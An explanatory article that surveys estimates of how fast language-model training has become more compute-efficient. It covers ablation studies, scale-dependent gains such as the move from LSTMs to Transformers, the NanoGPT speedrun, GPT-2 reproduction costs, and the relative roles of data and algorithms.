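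The higher estimates come from recent models and benchmark scores, and the lower ones mostly from older models or from loss. Progress may have sped up, and post-training may have improved benchmark scores more than text prediction. The lines also measure how fast followers catch up, and catching up is easier once there is a leading model to copy or learn from. The table cannot show how much each of these factors contributes to the difference.

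In February 2026, Ho reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI and gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Unlike most estimates, it is meant to cover all training compute, including post-training. Ho argued that the rate is at least several-fold because different methods all find rapid progress and the results agree with figures that AI companies have reported for computer vision. Ho also noted that OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b did much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with the same training compute. A comparison of GPT models on that test implies a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

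Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has guessed "maybe ~4x/year", according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. His guess is some evidence because he can see unpublished results, but outsiders cannot check it.

The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods share data. Scher, Whitfill and colleagues, and the benchmark study all relied on Epoch AI's compute estimates, and two of the three used Llama 3.1 to measure the effect of compute. The figure of ten is also a judgement rather than the result of any single calculation. Ho found it hard to believe that algorithms alone could produce this rate, which would imply a millionfold gain in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Much of the gain may come from better data and from methods that help more at larger scales.

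The remaining uncertainty matters for policy. *The Closing Window* (2026), which discusses how governments could restrain dangerous AI, cites yearly rates from threefold to sixtyfold and warns that rules based on training compute may eventually stop working. If a rule applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, developers could match a model at that threshold with a tenth of the compute after about two years at the threefold rate, or in less than seven months at the sixtyfold rate.

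### Evidence from later in 2026

Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a collection of its research on the subject up to September 2026, lists no newer yearly estimate of training efficiency. Other studies from 2026 measure related quantities. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 versions of models to estimate the best scores that developers can expect from a given amount of pre-training compute, and whether those scores change over time. A change in those scores is the vertical distance between two scaling curves, so converting it to an efficiency ratio would also require the slope of the older curve. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of a given level of performance had fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. This is the cost of using models, which also depends on hardware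 and on what companies charge.

AI companies can make a more direct comparison. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses made-up numbers to illustrate how they probably do this. A company trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, then uses the scaling curve for its 2025 methods to calculate how much compute those would have needed for the same performance. If the answer is 10^26 FLOP, the older methods need 3.3 times as much compute. Davidson suspects that rumours of tenfold yearly gains come from calculations like this one. Because both sets of methods come from the same company, differences between laboratories do not distort the result. However, the company still has to extrapolate the old curve beyond the largest model it trained with those methods. The ratio is also measured at the new level of performance, so it could differ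 from catch-up rates even if every measurement were perfect.

The most recent data suggest that models have begun to improve faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, November 2026) examines losses that OpenAI published for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Larger training runs also reduce loss, so this does not show that software progress became seven times as fast. Separating the effect of software from that of larger training runs would require the training compute of each model and a scaling curve for at least one of the older methods.

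## Why the same models can show rapid progress or none

According to the equation that Ho and colleagues fitted to language models, training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the algorithms responsible for that gain. They trained small models with and without the best-known improvements of the period and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Further experiments suggested that most of the rest came from two changes that save a larger share of the compute in larger training runs. Some of the measured progress may therefore have required no new ideas, because these two changes save more as companies train with more compute.

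### LSTMs, Transformers and mixtures of experts

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. After each token it updates a fixed-size memory of the earlier text. LSTMs were among the leading language models until the Transformer appeared in 2017. A Transformer compares each token directly with all the earlier ones, a calculation called attention. In training it can process all the tokens of a text at once, while an LSTM has to process them one after another. Its disadvantage is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

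In an ordinary, or dense, Transformer, every token passes through the whole network. A mixture-of-experts model replaces part of each layer with many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. It can therefore have far more parameters than a dense model that needs the same computation per token. DeepSeekMoE, for example, has 16 billion parameters but uses only 2.8 billion of them for any one token (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Greater Leverage*).

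### Gains that do not multiply

Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They replaced one component at a time with an older alternative and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest level that every variant reached:

| Modern component | Older alternative | Efficiency ratio |
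|---|---|---|
| Normalisation (rescaling of values) before each layer's main calculation | Normalisation after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | SGD, a simpler optimizer | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalisation | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | Below 1.05 |

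They then built a "Retro" Transformer that combined the old normalisation, word-order encoding, activation function and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate ratios predicts that the modern Transformer should be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro version, but the measured ratio was 1.33. The Retro Transformer was about six times as efficient as an LSTM, so the separate gains from the LSTM to the modern Transformer multiply to 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9.

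When components work well together, measuring the gain from each one separately can overstate the total. Suppose an old method with two components needs 40 units of compute and a new method needs 10. Putting either old component back into the new method raises the requirement to 30, because it fits badly with the other new component. Each change seems worth a factor of 3, or 9 in total, although the new method is only four times as efficient as the old one. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Ford Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T.

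The shortfall among Transformers is less certain than the one between LSTMs and Transformers. The ratio of 1.33 comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes, while individual training runs give 2.7, much closer to the predicted 3.55. For the full step from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, individual runs give 5.9, so 21.7 is far too high by either method.

Other data also show that separate gains can combine to less than their product. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over those six years, better recipes made training 3.7 times as efficient and better data made it 12 times as efficient. Multiplying these gives a 44-fold gain, but the combined improvement was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Patel and Han call the two gains mostly independent because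 adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But gains that add in scores multiply in compute only if the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute.

Gundlach and colleagues measured a factor of 7.9 in small experiments. For improvements they had not tested, they took rough figures from other research: a factor of 2 for mixtures of experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenizers, which split text into tokens. Even the generous step of multiplying all four gives only about 76, a factor of 290 short of the 22,000.

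### Two improvements that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing factor in the slopes of the scaling curves. They trained LSTMs and both kinds of Transformer at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, on the same web text. For each design, they fitted this equation to the best loss at each amount of compute, C:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−a)

The floor of 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can avoid because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent a describes how quickly the rest of the loss falls as compute grows. It was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the Retro Transformer and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. Ten times the compute therefore removes 14% of the LSTM's loss above the floor and 19% of the modern Transformer's. The two Transformers have nearly the same exponent, so modernising the components saved a similar share of compute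 at every size, while replacing the LSTM saved a share that grew with size.

The other scale-dependent improvement concerns how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute for a larger model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate, and trained a model called Chinchilla in this way. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this change using the loss equation that Hoffmann and colleagues had published, without new training runs. By their formula, the Chinchilla rule makes training 1.2 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 times at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 7 times at 10^23.

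They used 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as the typical budget of a large training run in 2023 and extended the curves to that point:

| Change | Efficiency ratio in 2023 | Effect of scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers with the Kaplan division | 352 | Grows |
| From the Kaplan to the Chinchilla division | 3.7 | Grows |
| All other improvements | 2.6 | Treated as constant |
| Total | About 3,360 | |

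Because the factors multiply, Gundlach and colleagues measured their shares on a logarithmic scale. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total, and the move to Transformers alone makes up 72%. The reconstruction is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data, better tokenizers and many small improvements could account for the gap, as could a small error in the exponents.

Summaries of this work often quote larger totals from earlier versions. For example, the abstract that Gundlach and colleagues published for a 2026 machine-learning conference gives a total of 6,930, while the revised paper gives 3,360. From 2012 to 2023, the revised total works out to a factor of 2.1 per year, and the 22,000 figure would work out to 2.5.

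### Why the ratio rises without a new algorithm

If two methods have different exponents, the efficiency ratio between them depends on the amount of compute. This follows from the fitted equations in four steps:

1. The old method's loss above the floor is A_old × C^(−a_old), and the new method's is A_new × C^(−a_new).
2. Suppose a developer trains a model with the new method and C_new of compute. The old method matches it with an amount C_old for which A_old × C_old^(−a_old) = A_new × C_new^(−a_new).
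3. Solving for C_old gives C_old = K × C_new^(a_new/a_old), where K = (A_old/A_new)^(1/a_old) is a constant.
4. Dividing by C_new gives the efficiency ratio, R = K × C_new^(a_new/a_old − 1).

If the exponents are equal, the power in the last step is zero, so the ratio is K at every scale. If the new method has the larger exponent, the ratio rises with compute. For the modern Transformer and the LSTM, the power is 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39, so using ten times the compute makes the ratio 2.4 times as large.

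Suppose developers keep using the same Transformer but increase their training compute 4.1-fold a year, which is close to the historical pace. The ratio to the LSTM then grows by a factor of 4.1^0.39, or about 1.73, each year. This looks like 73% progress a year, although the developers have invented nothing since the first year. After ten years, the ratio is about 240 times its original value. With the Retro Transformer's exponent, the apparent progress is 59% a year.

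The formula gives the ratio at the new models' performance level, which rises each year. The effect disappears at a fixed level. If a Transformer needs 10^20 FLOP to reach a certain loss in 2018, the same Transformer needs just as much in 2025. Scale dependence therefore cannot explain the falling lines in MIRI's analysis, which tracked the cheapest model above a fixed score.

### One series of models measured against two references

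Gundlach and colleagues illustrate the problem with a series of mixture-of-experts models that differ only in the amount of training compute. Measured against LSTMs, the series improves by about 63% a year. Measured against dense Transformers, it doesn't improve at all, because they assume that mixtures of experts are twice as efficient at every scale. In the following example, the starting ratio of 100 is made up:

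| Year | Training compute | Ratio to LSTMs | Ratio to dense Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 163 | 2 |
| 3 | 17 | 266 | 2 |
| 4 | 69 | 433 | 2 |

A company still using LSTMs in year 4 would need 433 times as much compute to match the latest model, while a company that already used mixtures of experts in year 1 would have gained nothing from better software since then. The growth rate measures how much the choice of method matters at each scale, not how quickly researchers find better methods.

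Compute-equivalent gain is another name for the efficiency ratio when the resource is training compute. Gundlach and colleagues propose reporting it as a function of compute. A single number is enough only if that function is flat. Otherwise, readers also need to know the reference version and the scale to interpret the number.

The 0% figure depends on mixtures of experts having a constant advantage over dense models, which is probably wrong. Tian and colleagues trained more than 300 models and found that the advantage grows with compute. Their formula predicts a more than sevenfold advantage at 10^22 FLOP for a model that uses about 3% of its experts at a time. To check this, they trained a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model did slightly better with about a seventh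 of the compute. This confirms the size of the advantage at one scale, but the evidence that it grows comes from the smaller models. If it grows, the series in the example also improves against dense Transformers, though with no new algorithm.

It is less clear how far this effect inflated the original 22,000. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that Ho and colleagues' method counts the growing advantage of Transformers as continuing progress. One reader doubts this in the comments on the version posted to the forum LessWrong, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*. The reader argues that the data include many models from after 2018 with different amounts of compute, so if later models were no better than earlier ones of the same size, the equation should show no progress.

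That reply works for data that contain only Transformers. But Ho and colleagues' data begin in 2012, and their equation gives LSTMs and Transformers the same exponents. A shared exponent would probably be too low for Transformers, so some of their improvement from scale would be mistaken for progress over time. The strong correlation between date and compute makes this error hard to detect. In their later study of benchmark scores, Ho and colleagues likewise assume that better software shifts the line relating compute to capability without making it steeper. They mention the alternative but leave it for future work, since testing it requires good models from the same period at very different scales.

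### Who benefits from scale-dependent gains

A gain that appears only at scale still benefits anyone who trains at that scale. If the reconstruction is right, a company with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in 2023 got a model that would have taken thousands of times as much compute with 2012 methods. The objection applies only to using the ratio's growth to measure how productive researchers were in each year.

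Developers with small budgets gained much less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have been worth only a factor of 20, compared with 32 for a decade of Moore's law. At the largest scales, software contributed far more than hardware.

The difference also matters for laws that limit training compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) discusses a proposed treaty that would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. The treaty would also restrict research, partly because the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. If much of that fall came from larger training runs, a cap would last longer than the proposal assumes, and the case for restricting research would weaken. This argument is sound for estimates that follow the best models upwards, but it does not apply to estimates at a fixed capability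 level, which also show rapid progress, although with large errors.

Even given these results, software could keep improving if compute stopped growing, because better data can raise performance at a fixed compute budget. Patel and Han found larger gains from data than from training recipes. Epoch AI's Anson Ho also notes that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

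Researchers may also find new methods with steeper curves. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports several, including one that starts training a large model from a smaller model's weights. The best was 1.55 times as efficient as a standard Transformer at 10^20 FLOP, and its advantage grew with scale. According to the paper, gains that stay constant with scale are more common than steeper curves.

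Past rates of progress may be a poor guide to research at fixed compute, and they could be too high or too low. Forethought describes two opposite effects. If much of the past progress depended on growing compute, progress should be slower without that growth. But larger budgets may also make new kinds of improvement available, and those could be more valuable than the earlier ones. The same uncertainty applies to forecasts of what automated researchers could achieve without more hardware.

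### Extending the curves by five orders of magnitude

The weakest part of the reconstruction is how far it extrapolates. Ho notes that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends their curve by about five orders of magnitude. The curve could bend within that range, and tests at different scales may disagree about whether an improvement depends on scale.

Because the ratio raises compute to a power, small errors in the exponents become large errors in the result. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents by 25% in each direction. When they kept the losses at 10^16 FLOP as measured, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, compared with their original estimate of 3,360. When they kept the coefficient A fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The second range is less informative because changing the exponent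 alone also changes the predicted losses at scales where the actual losses are known.

Even the statistical error of the fit noticeably changes the result. The LSTM's exponent has a confidence interval of plus or minus 0.001. With an exponent of 0.067, the modern Transformer's advantage grows 236-fold between 10^16 and 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, compared with 177-fold for an exponent of 0.068. By contrast, changing the assumed floor from 1.9 to anything between 1.6 and 2.2 had relatively little effect on the total.

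Gundlach and colleagues found that the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the measured progress in all these variations. That conclusion is more reliable than the figure of 3,360, which could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Their exponents for Transformers also agree with those of an independent study on similar data. There is no comparable check for LSTMs, because researchers have published very little on how these models scale.

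Larger experiments by Patel and Han, which went up to 10^19 FLOP, offer some support for the conclusion that changes among Transformers save little compute at a fixed scale. Their newest recipe and their oldest, GPT-2's, are both Transformers, and the improvement of 3.7 times over six years is only 1.24 times per year. However, Patel and Han did limited tuning, and some of the newer components are meant for longer texts or larger models, so these tests might not show their value. The experiments also included no LSTMs, so they cannot confirm the largest part of the reconstruction.

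Another objection is that the removal experiments covered too few improvements. A commenter on LessWrong listed more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. One of the paper's authors replied that they were trying to explain an estimate that ends in the first half of 2023, before most of these techniques appeared. The reply is fair for the 22,000 estimate, but it means we can learn little from the results about software progress since then. The study also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which now contributes much of the improvement in leading models.

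### How well an old method could do today

If better settings gave the LSTM a steeper curve, the gap between it and the modern Transformer would shrink. With an LSTM exponent of 0.075 instead of 0.067, estimated progress would fall from 73% to 40% a year, even though the Transformer was the same. A fair comparison therefore requires tuning the old method as much as the new one.

Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for every design, testing eight values at each of eleven model sizes. They also checked two common choices for LSTMs. Adding a second layer made the results worse at every scale, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised the loss of a small LSTM from 5.9 to 6.5. But the learning-rate tests used short training runs, and most other settings came from a 2017 study of much smaller data sets. Finding good settings for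 Transformers took the field several years, and the researchers acknowledge that a thorough search at all scales might improve the LSTM's curve.

A neglected method can have unused potential. Researchers long considered the optimizer SGD unsuitable for Transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that brought its performance close to that of Adam, which AdamW is based on. Gundlach and colleagues still measured a gap of 1.67 with the recommended settings, but the slopes of the two curves were almost equal.

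A comparison can still be unfair when both methods use the same settings. Wen and colleagues found that weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's parameters small, works best at about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW. Any shared value puts at least one of them at a disadvantage. The ranking of two optimizers can also reverse during training as the learning rate falls, so stopping a comparison early may give the wrong ranking.

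Enough improvements turn an old method into a new one. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compares Transformers with xLSTM, a redesigned descendant of the LSTM, and finds that xLSTM scales competitively, so reading text token by token is not what holds the old LSTM back. But xLSTM uses a different memory mechanism that researchers had to invent, and using xLSTM as the reference version would leave that invention out of the measured progress. Re-implementing old image-recognition networks with modern software similarly hides part of the progress since they appeared.

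### Which improvements depend on scale

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had earlier divided improvements into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at small and large scales, and compute-dependent ones, which give most of their benefit only with more compute. From published results, they estimated a ratio between 20 and 50 for the Transformer, which they counted as compute-dependent, and about 1.7 each for rotary encoding and layer normalisation, which they counted as compute-independent.

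The estimate for the Transformer, which comes from translation tests in the 2017 paper that introduced the design, provides a rough check on the extended LSTM curve. A basic Transformer trained with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP did at least as well as an older model trained with 7.7 × 10^19, a ratio of 23. The upper end of the estimate, about 50, comes from a comparison with an ensemble, a group of models used together. That figure is probably too high, because an ensemble's compute includes training every member. The equations fitted by Gundlach and colleagues give a ratio of around 90 between LSTMs and the Retro Transformer at 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP. The tasks and the older models differ, so the ratios need not agree, but the gap suggests that the extended curve may already somewhat overstate the Transformer's advantage at that scale.

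Sanderson and colleagues also trained small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Their baseline lacked all of the improvements in the following table. Multi-query attention and sparse attention both simplify the attention calculation, and FlashAttention organises it to suit the memory of graphics processors:

| Improvement | Ratio at 50 million parameters | Ratio at 110 million parameters |
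|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The last three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The two kinds of simplified attention made the smaller model less efficient and left the larger one about as efficient as before. Sanderson and colleagues take this to confirm that these methods are compute-dependent. However, the combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If that trend continued, those methods would soon give no gain. The advantage of the newer optimizers that Wen and colleagues tested also shrank as models grew. An improvement's benefit can therefore grow or shrink with scale, and a good result on a small model may overstate its value for a large one.

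In this experiment, the combined gain is close to the product of the separate gains, unlike in the results of Gundlach and colleagues. The products are 3.65 for the smaller model and 1.92 for the larger, and the measured gains are 3.48 and 1.80. This may be because Sanderson and colleagues added improvements to an old design, while Gundlach and colleagues removed them from a new one, whose remaining components may have depended on the missing part.

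These experiments are too limited to establish a trend. They cover only two model sizes, and each run stopped after 50,000 steps, although the full-size model needs about 600,000. Some of the reported ratios also conflict with the losses. In the larger model, both kinds of simplified attention ended with a lower loss than the baseline, so by the study's definition their ratios should be at least 1, but the paper gives 0.93 and 0.96.

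If the best improvements look useless in small experiments, researchers need a lot of compute to find them. Josephson (2025), a co-author of the study, draws this conclusion from it in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. He also reports Tom Davidson's objection that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments and that progress has not slowed even though few organisations can afford the largest training runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced processors, far more than most outsiders have. The LSTM experiments partly support Davidson. The modern Transformer was already 7.9 times as efficient at around 10^15 FLOP, and its steeper curve was visible in models that eight older graphics processors could train within three days.

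## What counts as cost and what counts as software

Most estimates of software progress in AI count arithmetic operations, but developers pay for processors by the hour. If a new program does the same arithmetic in half the time, its efficiency ratio is 2 if measured by time and 1 if measured by operations. The ratio also depends on what counts as software. A model trained on better text may need a tenth of the compute even if its training program hasn't changed, and people disagree about whether to call that algorithmic progress.

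### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It starts from a program by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, that reproduces the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. Entrants can change the model's design and the training procedure, but four things are fixed:

- The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on text kept out of its training.
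- The text comes from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages.
- The machine has eight H100 GPUs.
- The model may use no more than about 124 million parameters for each token.

Faster training times cannot come from newer chips or a better text collection. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, these records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

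Counting training tokens instead of time gives a similar ratio. According to *modded-nanogpt*, the competition's code page, one version reached the target in 3 minutes with 0.73 billion tokens. Karpathy's program needed 45 minutes and 10 billion tokens, which is 15 times as long and about 14 times as many tokens.

In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Hans Gundlach used AI tools to estimate how many operations each record-holder needed. The number of operations fell by almost the same factor as the running time. All other savings, such as keeping the processors busier, reduced the time by a factor of only about 1.1 over the whole competition.

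Gundlach estimates progress at about 1.6-fold a year, measured in operations. This rate spreads the roughly 30-fold gain over the seven years since GPT-2. Counted from the start of the competition, the same gain works out to about 6.5-fold a year. The lower rate is the better guide to the field's pace, because the early records mostly adopted techniques that researchers had developed since 2019. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to imported ideas, 3.0 to adapted ones and 1.6 to ideas invented in the competition.

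The small contribution from other savings also depends on the starting point. Karpathy's 2024 program already used highly optimised software, so the competition does not capture earlier gains of that kind. By METR's account, Parker Whitfill estimated that training GPT-2 had become 707 times faster since 2019 on fixed hardware. Whitfill's yearly rate of savings in operations is close to Gundlach's and compounds to a factor of 27 to 41 over seven years, which leaves a factor of roughly 17 to 26 for other savings.

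Gundlach gets a much smaller figure from training costs. The largest GPT-2 model cost $43,000 to $50,000 to train in 2019, and Karpathy reproduced it for $672 in 2024. Gundlach divides the original cost by 10 for cheaper hardware and by 3 for fewer operations, which leaves about $1,400 to $1,700. Other savings therefore account for a factor of only 2 to 2.5. Gundlach says the inputs could easily be off by a factor of four.

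Part of the disagreement is probably about what counts as software. Newer chips are much faster when they store numbers with fewer bits. Whitfill holds the hardware fixed and counts the gain from this as software. Gundlach compares the chips' advertised top speeds, so most of the same gain counts as hardware. The speed Gundlach uses for the H100 is about twice what the chip can reach in ordinary 16-bit training. Correcting for that would raise the factor for other savings to about 4.

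### Idle processors and one-off tricks

The fastest version so far makes it more important to choose which resource counts as cost. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) describes an entry that cut the time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7, bringing the total gain since 2024 to about 400-fold. The entry uses the machine's CPUs, which had been mostly idle while the GPUs trained the model, to build a table of which tokens tend to follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

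The new version takes one-sixth of the previous version's elapsed time, but it processes more text than even Karpathy's original program, which needed only 10 billion tokens. The usual formula for training compute leaves out the table because it covers only the neural network's arithmetic. The new model reaches the same loss as its predecessors, but using it always requires the table.

Elapsed time also depends on details outside the program. Brunborg's list of records gives one version's time as 176 seconds, then 179.8 under new timing rules and 180.8 with a newer software library. Many records improved the time by less than these differences.

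Some gains would not help anyone train a different model. One record came from ruling out impossible next tokens during the final test, and another from matching a setting to the lengths of FineWeb's documents. Gundlach also warns of tricks that work at only one scale, such as particular learning-rate adjustments. But overall, the gains were only slightly smaller for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, have adopted Muon, an optimizer that a contributor invented for the speedrun.

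The record times do not include the cost of finding the improvements. In July 2026, METR estimated that each further 1% gain costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two AI agents that worked for two weeks on a version of the competition that counts training steps. They lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, or 2%, using about 10,000 runs and 14,000 GPU-hours. If those runs were about as long as the record run, the 2% saving would make up for the computing used in the search only after about 500,000 further runs. The search therefore makes economic sense only if the improvement carries over to larger models.

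### GPT-2 for $73

Karpathy's later program nanochat trains a small chatbot from scratch. In January 2026, in a post quoted by Simon Willison (2026), Karpathy reported that it could beat the largest GPT-2 model on CORE, a combined score from 22 tests. Karpathy puts the cost at about $73, compared with about $43,000 for the original. The ratio between the same two training runs depends heavily on the resource:

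| Resource | GPT-2, 2019 | nanochat, 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $43,000 | $73 | 590 |
| Processor-hours | 5,376 | 24 | 220 |
| Elapsed time | 168 hours | 3.04 hours | 55 |
| Operations | About 10^21 | 4.3 × 10^19 | About 22 |

The ratio in elapsed time is lower than the ratio in processor-hours because OpenAI used 32 processors and Karpathy used eight. The operation count for GPT-2 is an estimate, since OpenAI did not publish how many passes over the training text it used. The figure in the table is based on an assumed ten passes. With twenty, the ratio in operations would rise to 44.

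In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes suggests that the roughly 600-fold fall in cost might break down into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from optimisations that use the hardware better, and 8 from better data. This is a rough guess that Byrnes did not check in detail.

The operation counts allow a partial check. Dividing the operations in each run by what its processors could have done at full speed shows how well the run used its hardware. Nanochat used about 50% of the available capacity. GPT-2 used about 12% if it made ten passes and 24% if it made twenty. The price of full-speed computing fell about 6.3-fold, counting the H100 at its 16-bit speed. The saving then divides as follows:

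| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess | GPT-2 with 10 passes | GPT-2 with 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Better use of hardware | 2.5 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Fewer operations | 40 (5 × 8) | 22 | 44 |

Byrnes's guess is close to the result for twenty passes. The check cannot separate algorithms from data, however, so the factors of 5 and 8 remain a matter of judgement. If they are right, the rate of software progress depends mostly on what one includes:

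| Included in software | Factor over seven years | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithms | 5 | 1.26 |
| Learning algorithms and better use of hardware | 12.5 | 1.43 |
| Learning algorithms, better use of hardware and better data | 100 | 1.93 |

Including the cheaper hardware as well gives the 2.5-fold a year that Karpathy reports for the total cost.

### Counting the same gain twice

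Suppose a company has 1,000 chips and its training runs use 60% of their capacity, the equivalent of 600 chips at full speed. It buys another 1,000, but the larger network causes delays and utilisation drops to 40%, the equivalent of 800 chips. Its engineers then rewrite the software and bring utilisation back to 60%, which gives the company the equivalent of 1,200 chips, twice the useful computing it started with.

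There are two consistent ways to divide the credit. Either the hardware doubled and the software kept utilisation where it was, or the new chips raised useful computing by a third and the engineers raised it by another half. Crediting the chips with a doubling and the engineers with a further 50% is a mistake, because it implies a threefold gain when the actual gain was twofold.

New chip features can cause the same error. If a new chip can calculate with fewer bits per number, engineers may have to change the training method before the feature is useful. The company might then count the resulting saving as software, although outside analysts have already counted it as part of the chip's higher speed.

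Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed that efficiency improves fourfold a year, which would make training 16,000 times as efficient over seven years. Byrnes suspects that double counting inflates this rate. Byrnes thinks that, apart from the Transformer, better learning algorithms have probably brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018. Methods for handling longer texts and better data could add to that, but Byrnes doubts that they add enough to reach 16,000. Optimisations are limited, since no program can use more than 100% of a chip or store a number in less than one bit.

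Amodei was estimating the current rate, and he thought progress had sped up since Hernandez and Brown's 2020 figure of 1.68-fold a year. Byrnes replies that Amodei must still believe in a total gain of at least 3,000-fold. That claim seems too strong, because a yearly factor that rose steadily from 1.68 to 4 over seven years would give a total gain of about 800-fold.

Amodei may also have meant a different resource, since he explains the gains in dollars. He says that new hardware has the same effect and notes that the 2020 figure leaves hardware out. If his fourfold rate includes chips that become 30% cheaper to use each year, software accounts for about threefold. Byrnes's objection therefore shows that the estimate is hard to interpret, but not that Amodei is wrong about the pace inside his own company.

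### Better data or better algorithms

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes this mainly to training on more text and on text that resembles benchmark tasks, including large amounts of synthetic mathematics and code. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages and may contain more information about obscure forum posts, but no benchmark measures that.

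Millidge drew on experience and offered little detailed evidence, but proposed a test: train old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han published an experiment of this kind in September 2026 and found that the gain from data was more than three times the gain from training recipes. The oldest data set, OpenWebText, contained about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to. The newest, UltraFineWeb, is much larger, and its creators used a trained classifier to select text likely to improve a model's performance.

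This is good evidence that data mattered more than recipes in small models on that test. The test combined ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions in English. Models trained on the Pile, a later data set than OpenWebText, did much worse on it, probably because the Pile includes a lot of computer code, patents and court opinions. A programming test might have ranked the two data sets the other way round. Better data also has less effect on estimates based on loss, where the model predicts a fixed set of texts whether or not they resemble benchmark questions.

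Patel and Han expect careful selection of training text to matter less in large models. Poor text takes up capacity that a small model needs, while a large model has much more to spare. Large models also need so much text that, after strict filtering, they would have to train on the remainder dozens of times, which works less well than using a larger collection of lower average quality. Newer recipes may matter more for large models, because many of them prevent large training runs from failing or running out of memory.

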